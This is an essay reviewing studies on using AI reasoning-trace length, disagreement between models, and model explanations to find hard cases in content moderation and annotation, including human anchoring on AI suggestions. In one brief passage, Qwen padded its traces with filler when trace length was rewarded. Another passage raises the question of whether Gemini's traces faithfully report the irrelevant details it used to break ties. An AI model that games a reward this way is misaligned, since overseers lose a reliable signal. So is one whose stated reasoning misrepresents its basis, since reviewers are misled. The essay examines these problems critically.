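A trace's length might be informative even when its text isn't. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) showed 1,854 US adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hateful-conduct policy taken from X (formerly Twitter).

Each post was an image made to look like a screenshot. Davidson randomly varied the author's apparent race and gender, the topic, the swearing, the replies and the number of likes. The post could also contain a generic insult, a sexist, homophobic, racist or anti-White slur, a reclaimed slur, or none of these. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 then judged the same pairs. Davidson compared the number of tokens in the models' reasoning with the seconds people took to click.

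The table shows the average effort per pair, and the extra effort when both posts used the same slur or neither used one.

| | Average effort | Extra effort when the slurs matched |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds, about 40% of the median time |
| o3 | 303 tokens | about 100% of the median |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 898 tokens | about 60% of the median |
| Grok 4 | 1,600 tokens | about 280% of the median |

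For all three models, traces were longer for matched pairs than for unmatched pairs, by an average of just over one standard deviation. If token counts were normally distributed, a randomly chosen matched pair would have a longer trace than a randomly chosen unmatched pair about 80% of the time. The true figure may differ because token counts are probably skewed.

The analysis covers 29,664 pairs, after Davidson dropped very fast and very slow responses. That total doesn't quite fit the description of the study, in which 1,854 people judged 15 pairs each, or 27,810 pairs. It equals exactly 16 pairs each. The discrepancy is unlikely to affect the results much.

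Across all the pairs, an extra standard deviation of reasoning length was associated with just over one extra second of human time. Matched slurs alone would produce roughly half of that association, so people and models also took longer on some of the same pairs for other reasons. For example, both tended to take longer when the two terms were similarly offensive.

Token counts are linked to how long a person takes to judge a pair, but the link is weak for any single pair. Judging by the reported statistics for Grok, token counts explain only about 1% of the variation between pairs in how long a person took. Much of the rest is probably noise, since people pause for many reasons.

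A bigger problem for moderation is that people and models were choosing between two posts, while platforms mostly judge posts one at a time. Two posts with the same racist slur are hard to rank even though each is easy to label by itself. The experiment doesn't show that a model writes more about a single post when people would disagree about it. Davidson also didn't test whether longer traces led to more mistakes.

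Of the three models, only Gemini supplied its traces at the time. When two posts were equally offensive, Gemini typically classed both as breaking the policy in its traces, then compared them on other details, such as whether a post attacked a person or a group. Some traces mentioned the author's identity or the number of likes. The policy doesn't mention likes, so if those traces are faithful, Gemini used an irrelevant detail to break ties.

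### Why length can help when the text doesn't

The length of a reasoning trace can indicate how hard a post was to label, even if the trace misstates or omits the reasons for the label. If a post contains one obvious slur, the trace can be short. If the evidence is mixed, the trace may go back and forth before reaching a label. Similarly, a person's hesitation can show that a question was hard, whatever reason they give for their answer.

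Results from other tasks give this idea some support. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for correct ones. But the two groups overlapped so much that length was a poor predictor of whether any single answer was correct.

Some models hardly vary the length of their traces. *m2sv* (2026) tested models on matching maps to street photographs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on examples that people found harder, but small Qwen models trained on the task wrote about the same amount every time, although they were more accurate after training. Rewarding length can also make it a useless sign of difficulty, as happened in the Netflix experiments when Qwen padded its traces with filler.

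A platform would therefore need to test trace length on its own model and posts, and repeat the test after each model update. A cut-off of 1,000 tokens would flag many of Grok's ordinary decisions and almost none of o3's.

### Disagreement between models as an alternative

Models also tend to disagree with each other on texts that divide people, as the comparison of 13 models showed. That comparison, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, which three human coders also labelled. If p is the share of models that give a text one of two labels, the disagreement score is:

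Disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

The score is the chance that two models drawn at random, with replacement, give different labels. It is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when one of the 13 differs and 0.26 when two do. In the studies where the human coders were more reliable, the average score was 0.075 for texts on which all three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they split. In the less reliable studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

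The human coders were the paper's authors, who are PhD students, and none of the tasks was about offensiveness. Still, how much people disagree is closer to what a platform wants to predict than how long they take to decide. The main drawback of comparing models is that it requires several models, while trace length requires only one. Repeated runs of one model can also reveal ambiguity, but how well this works varies.

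The disagreement can reveal problems with the rules as well as with the text. In one of the political science tasks, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans. A moderation team that reviews the posts its models disagree about might find that its policy has no rule for quoted slurs.

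Some texts will remain ambiguous even with clearer rules, so the researchers suggest reporting a range. If 200 of 1,000 posts are clearly offensive and another 100 are ambiguous, the share of offensive posts lies between 20% and 30%. They use disagreement between models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with human judgements of a random sample.

None of these studies compared trace length with disagreement between models on the same offensive posts, so it isn't clear whether one would identify hard cases that the other misses.

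### What happens when annotators read the reasoning

A trace might also help human annotators. In *ReasonScaffold*, Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) had annotators label 500 utterances from conversations, then review them with a model's reasoning beside each one. Annotators saw the model's explanation of the cues in the utterance and its examples of each category, but not its label. The researchers told them to change their own labels only if the reasoning revealed something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

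The two tasks were to decide whether an utterance was positive, negative or neutral, and whether it expressed an opinion. After the annotators read the reasoning, average agreement rose from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. Yet the annotators changed only 0.74% of the sentiment labels and 1.05% of the opinion labels.

It is surprising that so few changes had such a large effect. Changing 0.74% of labels can raise the share of matching pairs of labels by at most twice that, or 1.48 percentage points. Kappa divides the gain by the room for improvement over chance, so:

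Rise in kappa ≈ rise in raw agreement / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

0.22 ≈ 0.0148 / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement expected by chance must then be about 93%, which requires at least 96% of the sentiment labels to be the same. If so, annotators already agreed on about 98% of utterances before they saw any reasoning, and the rise in kappa comes from roughly seven of the 500. The reasoning may have clarified those seven, but seven utterances are too few to show that reasoning would help with a dataset like MD-Agreement, where annotators disagreed on more than half the tweets.

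Higher agreement could also come from anchoring, in which people move towards a suggestion because they saw it. Hiding the label reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it, since an explanation that focuses on an insult makes the model's label fairly obvious. If all the annotators read the same mistaken explanation, they could move to the same wrong label, and kappa would rise just as it would if the explanation were right.

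Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that anchoring is unlikely because annotators changed few labels and changed them in both directions. The direction of the changes is weak evidence, because a model that considers some utterances positive and others negative would also pull annotators in both directions. Comparing the revised labels with the model's hidden ones would be a better check. The study also had no group that reviewed its labels without seeing any reasoning, so some of the changes might just be annotators correcting slips.

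*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that showing people a model's explanations could sometimes bring their labels closer to the model's. Participants still wanted the explanations, and one said the explanations had helped in revising the labelling rules. An explanation can mislead people even when they like it and learn from it.

Seeing a model's suggested labels can shift people's own labels strongly towards them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people identify themes in conversations about health and local communities. In the main experiment, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 40% on average when annotators worked unaided, and by 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions. With the suggestions, annotators worked no faster but reported more confidence in their answers.

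Anchoring also changed the apparent findings. Unaided annotators found only four passages in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators shown GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19. When the researchers scored GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed.

These annotators saw labels without reasoning, so we can't tell from the result how strongly a trace alone would influence people. A study could test this by showing some annotators an argument that a post is offensive and others an equally good argument that it isn't. If each group moved towards the argument it was shown, the higher agreement within each group would be mostly due to anchoring.

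Even a fair explanation can do harm if it persuades annotators to agree when they disagree because they hold different views, since this would erase the human label distribution that the platform wanted to measure. With the two-pass design, the platform could preserve that distribution by keeping the labels annotators gave before they read the reasoning.
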